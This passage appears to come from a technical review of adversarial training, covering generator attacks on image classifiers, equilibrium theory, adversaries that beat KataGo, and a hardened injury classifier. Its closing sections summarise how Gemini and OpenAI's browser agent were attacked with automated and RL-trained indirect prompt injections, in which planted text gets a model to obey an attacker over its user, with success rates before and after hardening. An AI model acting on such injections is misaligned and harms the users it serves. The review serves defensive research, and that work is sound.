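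Training a generator against a changing classifier should help its attacks transfer, as an invented example shows. Suppose one classifier relies mostly on texture, another relies mostly on colour, and both make some use of shape. Altering the texture always fools the texture classifier and never fools the colour classifier, and altering the colour does the reverse. Altering the shape fools either one 60% of the time. A generator trained against a fixed texture classifier will alter only texture, so its attack will fail against the colour classifier. If the classifier can become either one during training, the generator does best by altering shape, which guarantees a 60% success rate, while choosing between texture and colour at random guarantees only 50%.

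Bose and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the order of the maximisation and minimisation doesn't matter and the game has an equilibrium $(f^*, g^*)$. Writing $\varphi$ for the quantity in the game, every classifier $f$ in the class then satisfies

$$\varphi(f, g^*) \ge \varphi(f^*, g^*).$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, no classifier in the class can have a lower average loss against the generator than $f^*$ does. This guarantees that the attack transfers, but not that it is strong. If the class contains a classifier that resists nearly every allowed perturbation, the guaranteed loss is small.

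The proof requires the class of classifiers to be convex, meaning that blending the outputs of any two members gives another member. The class of all possible classifiers meets this condition, as do linear classifiers with fixed features. Neural networks of a fixed architecture generally don't, and Bose and colleagues say they did not prove the result for such networks. The proof also requires a generator that can represent any attack within the limit. For practical networks, the theorem is a reason to expect transfer, but experiments have to show whether it happens.

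### How well the generator transferred

On CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation limit of about 8/255, the generator's attacks transferred very well to undefended networks. With VGG-16 as the source model, they caused error rates of 85% to 98% on five architectures, compared with 59% to 65% for the best per-image attack. The gap was smaller with ResNet-18 as the source, where the generator caused error rates of 80% to 97% and the best per-image attack 74% to 90%.

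The generator's advantage over per-image attacks depended on the setting. With a wide ResNet as the source, an early version caused an error rate of 40.8% on VGG-16, compared with 69.1% for the best per-image attack, although a newer version reached 86.2%. When the attacker knew the victim's architecture and had its full training data, the generator caused an error rate of 98.5% on CIFAR-10, while the best per-image attacks reached 99.9%.

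Hardened models were much more difficult to attack. Bose and colleagues attacked the public networks that Mądry's group had trained with PGD and networks hardened with ensemble adversarial training.

| Victim | Error without attack | Best per-image attack | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD training | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 12.9% | 17.2% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble training (four networks) | 12.8–21.5% | 28.8–42.2% | 41.4–52.2% |

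The generator beat the attacks it was compared with in every case, but it added only about 9 points of error to the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack, which can use that network's gradients, raises the network's error rate to about 56%. The generator therefore missed most of the errors that were possible within the limit.

Bose and colleagues describe the source models in these tests as non-robust, so the results mainly show transfer from ordinary networks to hardened ones. In an appendix, they report that adding various forms of adversarial training to the generator's opponent "consistently leads to the most effective attack". They think a robust opponent gives the generator a richer signal to learn from. This is the most direct evidence that training against a hardened classifier can improve a generator's attacks, but they give no figures comparing attacks with and without the extra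 training. Even without it, the opponent trains on the generator's output, which hardens the opponent to some extent.

### Hardening the discriminator

An attacker can also leave the classifier unchanged and harden the discriminator. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this in AI-GAN. Its discriminator is trained to judge whether an image has been perturbed and to identify the image's true class, using examples made with seven steps of PGD for the second task. The generator is trained to make both the classifier under attack and the hardened discriminator assign the target class to its images. If hardened networks do rely on widely shared features, having to fool the discriminator as well should push the generator towards changes that transfer to other models.

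Bai and colleagues write that the robust discriminator strengthens the generator's attacks and stabilises training. They did not train the same generator with an ordinary discriminator, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the hardening contributed. AI-GAN differs from AdvGAN in other ways too, including a pretrained encoder and a single generator for all target classes.

In black-box tests using dynamic distillation, Bai and colleagues report success rates for AI-GAN that are about 1 to 3 percentage points higher than AdvGAN's on two MNIST networks and 2 to 3 points lower on two CIFAR-10 networks. They probably did not rerun AdvGAN on their own networks, because all four of its figures match those Xiao and colleagues had published, although the two CIFAR-10 figures appear to be swapped between architectures.

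AI-GAN's results against hardened models don't show a clear benefit either. In 11 of 12 tests, its success rate was within 3.5 percentage points of that of ordinary PGD, which uses no discriminator. The exception was an MNIST network hardened with FGSM, where AI-GAN reached 20.9% and PGD 10.7%.

### The missing comparison

Generators don't automatically transfer better or worse than per-image attacks. *AIM* (2025), a generative attack, starts from the view that generators often transfer better but can overfit the source network they train on. To reduce this overfitting, it guides the generator with an additional image from another class. For per-image attacks, researchers have also altered the source network itself. One method, described in the review by Wang and colleagues, fine-tunes the source until its predictions agree more closely with those of an independently trained network. A generator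 could train on a source prepared this way, or on a hardened one, without changing its design.

No experiment seems to have trained the same generator on ordinary, lightly hardened and heavily hardened copies of one network, then tested it on separate ordinary and hardened networks. Such an experiment would need the same perturbation limit throughout and a PGD attack from each source for comparison. The per-image results suggest that lightly hardened sources should work best against ordinary convolutional networks, and heavily hardened sources against hardened ones. If PGD showed this pattern and the generator did not, the generator probably failed to learn the perturbations the hardened source made available. The comparison should therefore also report how often each generator fools its own source.

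## Whether training attacker and classifier against each other settles down

A defender can also train a generator alongside the classifier. The generator can then adapt to each change in the classifier's weights and keep supplying new examples for adversarial training. The two networks might eventually reach a point where neither can improve against the other. Even then, the classifier would have faced only one kind of attacker, so its accuracy also has to hold up under PGD or AutoAttack.

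### Training with a generator

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, trained a classifier and a generator together on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. Their generator takes $\Delta$, the gradient of the classifier's probability for the true label with respect to the pixels, and turns it into a perturbation $G(\Delta)$. It doesn't receive the image itself.

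Each training step has two parts. The defender first computes $\Delta$ for a batch of images and updates the generator to lower

$$f(x + G(\Delta))_y + c \, \|G(\Delta)\|_2^2,$$

where $f(\cdot)_y$ is the classifier's probability for the true label $y$. The first term falls as the classifier becomes less sure of the right answer, and the second keeps the perturbation small. If $c$ is too low, the generator learns huge perturbations, and if it is too high, the generator outputs almost nothing. The defender then takes another batch and updates the classifier to lower the average of its losses on clean and perturbed images.

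Lee and colleagues reasoned that one generator update per classifier update is enough if the classifier changes slowly, because the generator then stays close to its best attack. But they set the generator's learning rate to a thousandth of the classifier's, so it is doubtful that the generator kept up with the classifier.

The method raised a small network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 77.5% to 80.3%, while training on FGSM examples raised it to 78.1%. The network also resisted one-step gradient attacks better than the FGSM-trained one, but such attacks are a weak test. Lee and colleagues did not run PGD, and there appears to be no published figure for their method under PGD or AutoAttack.

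Some later methods also give the generator the classifier's gradient. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) collects published CIFAR-10 results for two of them, L2L and L2L-DA. Under 100 steps of PGD, a classifier trained with L2L kept 52.1% accuracy, one trained with L2L-DA kept 38.4%, and one trained with ordinary PGD training kept 45.3%. The figures come from different papers, so differences in networks and training may explain part of the spread. Wang and Yu's generator-trained classifier is in the same range, at 44% under ten steps.

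### Making the perturbations more varied

Baytaş and Deb argued that a generator trained only to raise the classifier's loss produces weak perturbations because it can converge on one subtle change. They changed the generator's input and objective. Their generator turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation without taking the image as input, so every draw gives a different pattern that could be added to any image. They also clipped its output to the limit of 8/255 instead of using a $\tanh$, which had pushed most pixels to the extremes.

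The new objective compares the classifier's internal features for a batch of clean images with its features for the perturbed versions. The generator is trained to maximise the optimal transport distance between the two sets, which is the smallest total squared distance over all ways of matching one set to the other. The classifier is trained to label the perturbed images correctly and to keep the optimal transport distance small. Each network gets one update per batch.

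Baytaş and Deb tested the finished CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD, a Carlini-Wagner attack, and AdvGAN generators that they trained from scratch on each hardened classifier. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

| Attack | PGD-trained | Generator-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| AdvGAN, newly trained | 85.0% | 72.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.9% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 45.3% | 48.6% |
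| Carlini-Wagner, 20 steps | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 46.5% | 27.5% |

The generator-trained classifier is more accurate than the PGD-trained one after 20 steps of PGD, but much less accurate after 100 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its accuracy was still falling as the attacks got longer, while the PGD-trained classifier's had levelled off. The paper gives the same perturbation limit for every attack, so the generator-trained classifier's robust accuracy is at most 27.5%. Baytaş and Deb did not run AutoAttack, which might lower that bound further.

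The AdvGAN row is a rare test of a retrained attacker. AdvGAN lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained classifier by about 2 points and that of the generator-trained one by about 22. The gap was similar on CIFAR-100, at about 4 and 22 points, and smaller on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, at about 3 and 13. As in Wang and Yu's experiments, training with a generator seems to leave a classifier more vulnerable to a newly trained generator than training with PGD does.

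It is also unclear how much the varied perturbations helped. On CIFAR-10, Baytaş and Deb's classifier had 57.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy fell to 52.0% when they trained the generator on the plain loss instead, and to 24.6% when they kept the new generator but removed the distance term from the classifier's loss. Most of the measured robustness thus came from the distance term. The generator's objective mattered more on SVHN, where switching to the plain loss cut accuracy from 60.5% to 29.3%.

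### Learning the settings of PGD

A network can also choose the attack's settings instead of generating the perturbation itself. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a strategy network that takes each image as input and chooses the perturbation limit, step size and number of steps for PGD. PGD then uses these settings to compute the perturbation against the classifier's current weights.

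Choices such as the number of steps have no gradient, so the strategy network learns by trial and error. It assigns a probability to each setting, the defender samples settings according to these probabilities, and training makes high-scoring settings more likely. The score rises with the classifier's loss on the resulting examples. It also rises with the classifier's resistance to a standard PGD attack and its performance on clean images, both measured after one trial update on those examples. The strategy network is therefore only partly an opponent, since the last two terms reward it for improving the classifier.

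On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet trained with the method reached 53.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.7% for standard PGD training. Under 50 steps of PGD, it reached 56.1%, compared with 54.9%. Combining the method with AWP, a defence that also perturbs the classifier's weights during training, gave 55.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.9% for AWP alone. These gains are modest, but they hold under AutoAttack, which neither Lee and colleagues nor Baytaş and Deb used.

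Jia and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the CIFAR-100 figures in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*. Baytaş and Deb reported 45.8% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 38.3% under the long Carlini-Wagner attack. A year later, Jia and colleagues used a deeper network of the same type and reached 31.9% under AutoAttack, which they described as better than the leading published result without extra data. A stronger attack would probably have lowered Baytaş and Deb's figures considerably.

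Early in training, the strategy network's choices covered every allowed perturbation limit from 3 to 15 on the 0-to-255 scale, but by the end a few large values dominated. The network chooses only three settings, and PGD still searches each image afresh, so this contest has much less room to cycle than one over the perturbations themselves. Jia and colleagues also proved a convergence result, but it assumes that the score is strongly concave in the strategy network's weights, with a single well-defined peak, which is generally not true of neural networks. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the classifier's gradients become small on average, which doesn't establish that the classifier is robust.

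### A game with two patterns

A small game shows why some contests cycle and others settle down. Suppose a generator can learn one of two perturbation patterns, A or B, and the defender can harden the classifier against one of them. To use invented numbers, the attack succeeds with probability 0.1 if the classifier is hardened against the pattern in use and 0.8 otherwise.

| | Hardened against A | Hardened against B |
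|---|---|---|
| Generator uses A | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Generator uses B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the generator uses A, the defender hardens the classifier against A and the attack's success rate drops to 0.1. The attacker then retrains the generator, which switches to B, and the success rate returns to 0.8. The defender hardens against B, the generator switches back to A, and the cycle repeats forever, so the measured success rate depends on who trained last. MalGAN and a malware detector followed the same pattern over ten alternations, with even larger swings in the success rate.

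The defender can do better by keeping both classifiers and choosing between them at random for each input. If the defender uses the one hardened against A with probability $q$, the two patterns succeed with probability

$$\text{A: } 0.8 - 0.7q, \qquad \text{B: } 0.1 + 0.7q.$$

The attacker will use whichever pattern is more likely to succeed, so the defender should set $q$ to one half, which gives both patterns a success probability of 0.45. By the same reasoning, an attacker who mixes the patterns equally gets 0.45 against either classifier. Neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is a mixed equilibrium because both sides randomise, and the game has no pure equilibrium, in which each side would make one fixed choice. The result holds only if the attacker does not know which classifier will handle an input, since an attacker who knows can succeed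 with probability 0.8.

Now suppose the defender can train a third classifier that covers both patterns. If it holds each pattern's success probability to 0.1, the attacker gains nothing by switching and training settles down. If covering both is harder, each pattern might succeed with probability 0.3. That is still better for the defender than 0.45, but alternating training may never find this classifier, because a defender who looks only at the latest pattern will always prefer the classifier specialised for it, which holds that pattern to 0.1. Training equally on stored examples of both patterns would lead the defender to choose the general classifier, since the attack's success probability against a specialised one would average 0.45 on those examples.

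Storing old examples stops working if new patterns never run out. With $n$ patterns, of which the classifier can cover any $k$ at a time, the best random mixture holds the attack to

$$0.8 - 0.7 \, \frac{k}{n}.$$

If the classifier covers only one pattern, this is 0.45 with two patterns and 0.73 with ten, and it approaches 0.8 as $n$ grows. A defender could cover every pattern seen so far and still face a success rate of 0.8 in each new round. This seems to be what happened in the thirty rounds run by Dunn and colleagues, in which the defender kept all the earlier images.

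PGD training within a perturbation limit is closer to the case where one classifier can cover every attack, because the defender doesn't rely on a list of known patterns. The lowest success rate the attacker can be held to then depends on how many attacks the classifier can cover at once, and on CIFAR-10 it is far from covering them all.

### When an equilibrium exists

Real attackers have far more than two options. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a two-class problem in which the attacker can move every input anywhere within the limit, and neither side randomises. The attacker receives a small penalty, either for each input moved or for the distance. They proved that this game has no pure equilibrium.

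The proof works through each side's best response to the other. An attacker who is penalized for changing inputs moves only those close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. When the penalty is applied per input, the attack removes the correctly labelled inputs from a strip beside the boundary. Only inputs of the other class remain there, so the defender's best response is to relabel the strip. This moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one.

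Pinot and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can never give a perfect defence, because a different attack will always work better on the retrained classifier. Their theorem doesn't quantify how much better. If a generator's success rate rises from 11.0% to 11.2% after every retraining, the attacker and classifier never reach an equilibrium, but for practical purposes the defender has stopped the attack.

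The proof depends on the penalty. Without it, the attacker does no worse by moving every input as far as possible towards the boundary, including those that can't cross it. For two classes with bell-shaped distributions, the best boundary can then stay where it was, so there is a trivial pure equilibrium.

They also proved that a random mixture of two classifiers can always beat a single one under their penalties, and built such a mixture for CIFAR-10. It kept 55% accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to mixtures, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this gain came from a flaw in the attack. The adapted PGD follows the average of the two networks' gradients. If the networks are vulnerable to changes in different directions, the average can point between those directions and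 fool neither network. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack goes through the networks in turn and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's average accuracy. Under this attack, the mixture did worse than a single adversarially trained network.

Mixing still has a sound theoretical basis. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) proves that approximate mixed equilibria exist when both sides randomise, so the defender can get as close as desired to the best guaranteed result. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, and that the attacker can move each input anywhere within the limit without penalty.

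Their example resembles the game with two patterns. Half of the inputs belong to one class and lie at 0, and the rest belong to the other class and lie at −1 or +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier assigns the second class only to inputs on the far left, and another does so only on the far right. The attacker can make either one wrong on every input. If the defender chooses between them at random, the attacker can move an input at 0 left or right, but either move fools only one of them, so the error rate under attack falls from 100% to 75%. The attacker has to randomise too, because if every input at 0 moved right, the defender could switch to the first classifier and cut the rate to 50%.

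On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks against attacks on the current mixture. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by just over 1 percentage point, and a mixture of two took about four times as long to train. Meunier and colleagues tested the mixtures with adapted gradient attacks of the kind Dbouk and Shanbhag criticised, so even this small gain may be overstated. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives conditions under which mixtures help, and *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) proposes another algorithm for finding mixtures.

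### Why alternating training can miss it

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) presents a game with a pure equilibrium that alternating training never reaches. The classifier is linear and there are two classes. Each input feature averages $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, and the features are independent given the class. The attacker can shift every feature by up to $\epsilon$ without penalty.

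For example, a feature might have $\mu = 0.01$ and a limit of 0.02, the values in one of their experiments. The classifier first learns a positive weight for this feature. The attacker shifts it by 0.02 against that weight, so its average in the positive class becomes −0.01. A classifier retrained on the shifted data learns a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original feature the other way, which makes the average 0.03, and the retrained weight becomes positive again. The weight changes sign in every round because the limit is larger than $\mu$, so the attacker can reverse the sign of the feature's average.

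At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which brings its average to zero in both classes. The feature is then uninformative, so the best classifier gives it no weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium in this game has the same classifier, which ignores all features the attacker could reverse. An attacker who always makes the largest useful shift will never produce the data that leads the defender to that classifier.

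Their simulation had 2,000 such features and one sturdier feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier that was 100% accurate on clean data and 0% accurate under attack. They then wrote the attacker's best response directly into the training loss, so that each update to the weights accounted for how the attack would change. This raised accuracy under attack to about 70% and lowered accuracy on clean data to about the same level.

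These results don't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, because Balcan and colleagues' attacker isn't penalized for useless changes. Once the classifier ignores a feature, the attacker gains nothing by shifting it. Even a small penalty would make the attacker stop, the feature would become informative again, and the classifier would start to use it.

The outcome depends heavily on how much each side retrains before the other responds. Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. With one gradient step per round, alternating training was about as robust as their corrected method. A second step per round lowered its robust accuracy by about 10 points, and a third brought the drop to almost 20. This may explain why the contests with MalGAN cycled so sharply. The defender there retrained the detector fully before the attacker responded, whereas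 PGD training usually makes only one update per attack.

PGD training doesn't simply settle either. It can lead to robust overfitting, where a classifier's accuracy under attack keeps rising on its training images but starts to fall on new ones. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes this to the classifier memorising fragile features after the defender lowers the learning rate. It also points out that earlier equilibrium theory can't explain this behaviour, because it covers only toy models and players who don't learn over time.

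### What this means for a generator of limited capacity

A generator uses the same weights for every image, so it can't choose each perturbation as freely as the attackers in Pinot and colleagues' and Meunier and colleagues' papers. The penalty that Pinot and colleagues assume fits many generators, because Lee and colleagues penalise the size of every perturbation and AdvGAN's hinge loss penalises large ones. Generators that only clip their output, such as Baytaş and Deb's, have no penalty within the limit, as Meunier and colleagues assume. A generator with random input can also randomise, but only among the patterns its weights can produce.

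In Balcan and colleagues' game, the worst perturbation depends only on the label, so even a generator with limited capacity could produce it from the label alone. Their assumption of complete retraining also fits an attacker and defender that take long turns. However, their assumption that the classifier is linear and the features are independent does not hold.

A mixed equilibrium must exist for any particular pair of networks, because computers store weights with finite precision, which makes the game finite, and every finite game of this kind has one. But it might require a mixture of more networks than anyone could train. Even a classifier that reached equilibrium with its generator could fail against PGD.

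### Successful attacks and useful training examples

Joint training assumes that the best attacks to train on are those that fool the classifier most often. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested this on text in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*. In their main task, a classifier reads two passages and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People had written attacks on such classifiers in three rounds, targeting stronger classifiers in the later rounds. Sinha and colleagues used only the first round to make new training examples, then tested the classifier on all three.

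The study compared several attack generators. TextFooler replaces the words that matter most to the classifier with words of similar meaning. Direct imitation fine-tunes a language model on the human attacks to write similar ones. Steered imitation adds a small classifier that guides the text towards the intended label, and it often recombines phrases from the human attacks. In the table, attack success counts only examples with correct labels, and the target is a classifier already trained on the first round.

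| Added training examples | Attack success | Correct labels | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 98% | 51% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Direct imitation | 87% | 39% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitation | 88% | 78% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

TextFooler fooled the classifier most often, but training on its examples lowered accuracy in the second round and barely changed it in the third. Both imitation methods fooled the classifier less often, but training on their examples helped accuracy far more. Training on examples from a text-generating GAN didn't help, leaving accuracy at 29.5% in both later rounds, though Sinha and colleagues don't report the GAN's success rate.

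Wrong labels don't explain the difference, because direct imitation helped more than TextFooler despite producing fewer valid attacks. Multiplying attack success by the share of correct labels gives about 50% for TextFooler, 34% for direct imitation and 69% for steered imitation. These percentages are rough because the label checks covered only 100 examples per method. The benefit was much smaller in a second task, detecting hate speech, where steered imitation raised the score on later rounds by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and direct imitation lowered it slightly.

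The image experiments show hints of the same effect. Baytaş and Deb got a better defence from a generator that spread out the classifier's features than from one that only raised the classifier's loss, at least against 20-step PGD. Jia and colleagues went further and scored attack settings partly on how robust the classifier became after training on them. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the extra scoring terms raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.9%.

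Sinha and colleagues tested the improved classifiers on later rounds of attacks that people had already written against other models, so the gains show better resistance to a fixed set of human attacks. People who could see the improved classifiers' answers might have found different weaknesses.

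## Learned attackers against hardened Go programs and text models

Researchers have also trained attackers against Go programs and language models, and defenders have hardened both by training them on the resulting attacks. As in the GAN experiments, the attacker can then train again on the hardened target. But none of these attackers is part of a GAN, and most get no gradients from the target. Instead, they use reinforcement learning, trying many attacks and making the successful ones more likely, or they search for a working attack through repeated queries. There is usually no perturbation limit, since a Go adversary may play any legal move and an attacker who plants text for a language model may write almost anything. As a result, these attacks have no equivalent to the ceiling on a generator's success against a PGD-trained image classifier.

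### Hardening KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. KataGo gets stronger with more search, which is measured in "visits" per move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, after training with less than 14% of the computation KataGo had used. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo's network misjudges, and then capturing the group.

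*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hardening could remove this weakness. Go should favour the defender, because the attacker has few options on each turn and people can easily learn to stop the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against frozen copies of each hardened program. The adversaries could query the program's network but could not access its weights or gradients. They first played against a version that used very little search, and the amount of search increased as they improved.

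KataGo's developer had already added a defence in December 2022, starting a small share of self-play games from positions typical of the ring attack, and the original adversary stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries that beat the December 2023 version. One won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with another ring attack. The other won 91% at 512 visits with an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data, and by May 2024 the adversaries' win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary against the May version, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

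Treating the 65%, 3% and 75% as win rates for one attack before hardening, after hardening and after retraining gives a recovered share $R$ of 116%. However, the adversary that won 75% was a different network from the one that won 65%, although both started from the same earlier adversary.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until KataGo stopped improving. They then trained the adversary against the hardened program. As a separate defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the convolutional architecture caused the vulnerability.

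The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won, and their training computation as a share of the program's.

| Defence | Visits | Win rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
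| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer only briefly, while the adversary's total includes the compute used to train the original adversary it started from. The other totals also include compute used to train earlier adversaries. Fine-tuning the adversary that beat the May 2024 version took 293 days on a single graphics processor, less than 1% of the compute KataGo's training had used.

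Over the nine rounds, hardened versions usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and later adversaries beat the earlier versions. The training therefore did not simply cycle between old strategies, as alternating training can in small games. But every adversary found another form of the ring attack. These forms look only slightly different to people, yet training KataGo to stop one did not reliably teach it to stop the next.

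Three of the nine adversaries did badly against the versions they had trained on. The final adversary beat all of those versions, so Tseng and colleagues think the three adversaries failed because they had got stuck during training, rather than because the versions were robust.

Hardening made KataGo harder to exploit when it searched more deeply. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Hardening also weakened KataGo's play, since the unhardened version beat the nine-round version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

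Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by how much computation an attacker needs to train an adversary that beats the program a given share of the time. For a 50% win rate, this can't exceed the computation used to train the program itself, because a copy of the program would win half its games. Experiments can give only an upper limit, since someone may find an attack that takes less computation. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as hardening the program against them, but the defender had to find each attack before hardening the program against it.

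### Measuring an attack in minutes

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how much working time an attack took. Their classifier reads three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and is meant to reject the fourth if it introduces an injury. The attackers were people, because no program could reliably check whether a sentence described an injury. The researchers also tried to train a language model as the attacker, rewarding it for text on which two classifiers disagreed. But it often produced harmless sentences that one classifier had wrongly rejected, and its output lacked variety.

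The classifier went through three rounds of hardening. In the first, contractors wrote examples by hand, and in the second, a language model paraphrased them. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After all three rounds, the average time a contractor needed to find an injury the classifier missed rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Contractors saw the classifier's score as they edited, so they could adapt to the hardened version. These figures are therefore closer to a retrained attacker's results than to a fixed attacker's.

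Papers on GAN-based attacks report success rates instead. When an attacker can keep trying, the success rate depends on how long they try. If successes come at a steady average rate of one every $T$ minutes, the probability of at least one within $B$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-B/T}.$$

How useful an increase in $T$ looks as a defence depends on how much time the attacker has. Doubling $T$ from 13 to 26 minutes lowers the chance of success from 90% to 68% for an attacker with half an hour, but only from almost 100% to 99% for one with two hours.

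Nearly all the effort of attacking with a generator goes into training it, so the success rate is a poor guide to that effort unless the researcher also reports how much training the generator needed. An attack that regains its old success rate after one epoch of retraining, as MalGAN did, is a much greater threat than one that needs weeks.

Contractors' examples that fooled the final injury classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, which suggests that hardening removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. But Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, later judged that the classifier was not really robust. He reported that a colleague using the tool needed about 40 minutes to make it accept a sentence that plainly described a violent death. He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the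 classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. He thought retraining after many small batches of attacks might have forced the contractors to find more varied ones.

### Gemini before and after the attacks adapted

Developers of language models now use similar methods against prompt injection. In the indirect form, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model will read while working for a user. The attack succeeds if the model follows those instructions instead of the user's.

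*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google hardened Gemini 2.5. Google used automated attacks to produce thousands of successful injections, then trained the model to ignore them and carry out the user's request. Each attack queries the model repeatedly to find a text that works across many conversations, so the text is more like a universal perturbation than a separate PGD attack on each input.

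Injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then reran three attacks directly against Gemini 2.5, each in an email scenario and a calendar scenario. The average success rate across these six tests was 42%, down from 89% on Gemini 2.0. The strongest attack still succeeded 53.6% of the time with email, which the hardening data had included, and 94.6% of the time with the calendar, which it had not. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that testing only the old injections would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

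Hardening didn't increase the number of queries the calendar attack needed either. It took 2,160 queries to reach 94.6% success on Gemini 2.5, half as many as it used to reach 100% on Gemini 2.0. Another attack, which searches among random-looking strings, fell from 98.6% to zero in the same scenario. Measured robustness therefore depends heavily on which attack a tester reruns. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, so hardening was not the only change between the two sets of tests. Shi and colleagues think the extra capability probably made the natural-language attacks harder to stop.

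### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained with reinforcement learning to attack the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The attacker can try a prompt injection in a simulator, see how the agent reasons and acts, and revise the injection before submitting it. OpenAI trains the agent on the successful attacks and repeats the process. It published no attack success rates from before or after hardening.

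*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attacker of the same name in more detail. The researchers trained it alongside a varied group of defending models, using about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to stop one strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Later attackers were nearly always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so this contest did not simply cycle either.

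According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the finished attacker succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to harden GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the hardened model in the same kind of scenario, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. On attacks and tasks kept out of training, including the strongest half of GPT-Red's stored attacks, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

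GPT-Red falls between a fixed and a retrained attacker. It could query GPT-5.6 and revise each attack, but no published result covers a version whose weights OpenAI updated against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained alone against a frozen defender were better at beating that defender but worse against others. A specialist trained against GPT-5.6 might therefore do better than 4%.

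### The cases compared

| Target | Attacker | Retrained on hardened target? | Before hardening | After hardening | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, attack positions | Trained Go adversary | Yes | 65% | 3% | 75% |
| KataGo, nine rounds | Trained Go adversary | Yes | 97% | A few percent | 59% |
| Injury classifier | People with a tool | People adapted | 13 minutes per failure | Most old examples failed | 26 minutes per failure |
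| Gemini | Automated searches | Searches rerun | 92% | 18% | 0% to 94.6% |
| Atlas browser agent | Trained language model | Not stated | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
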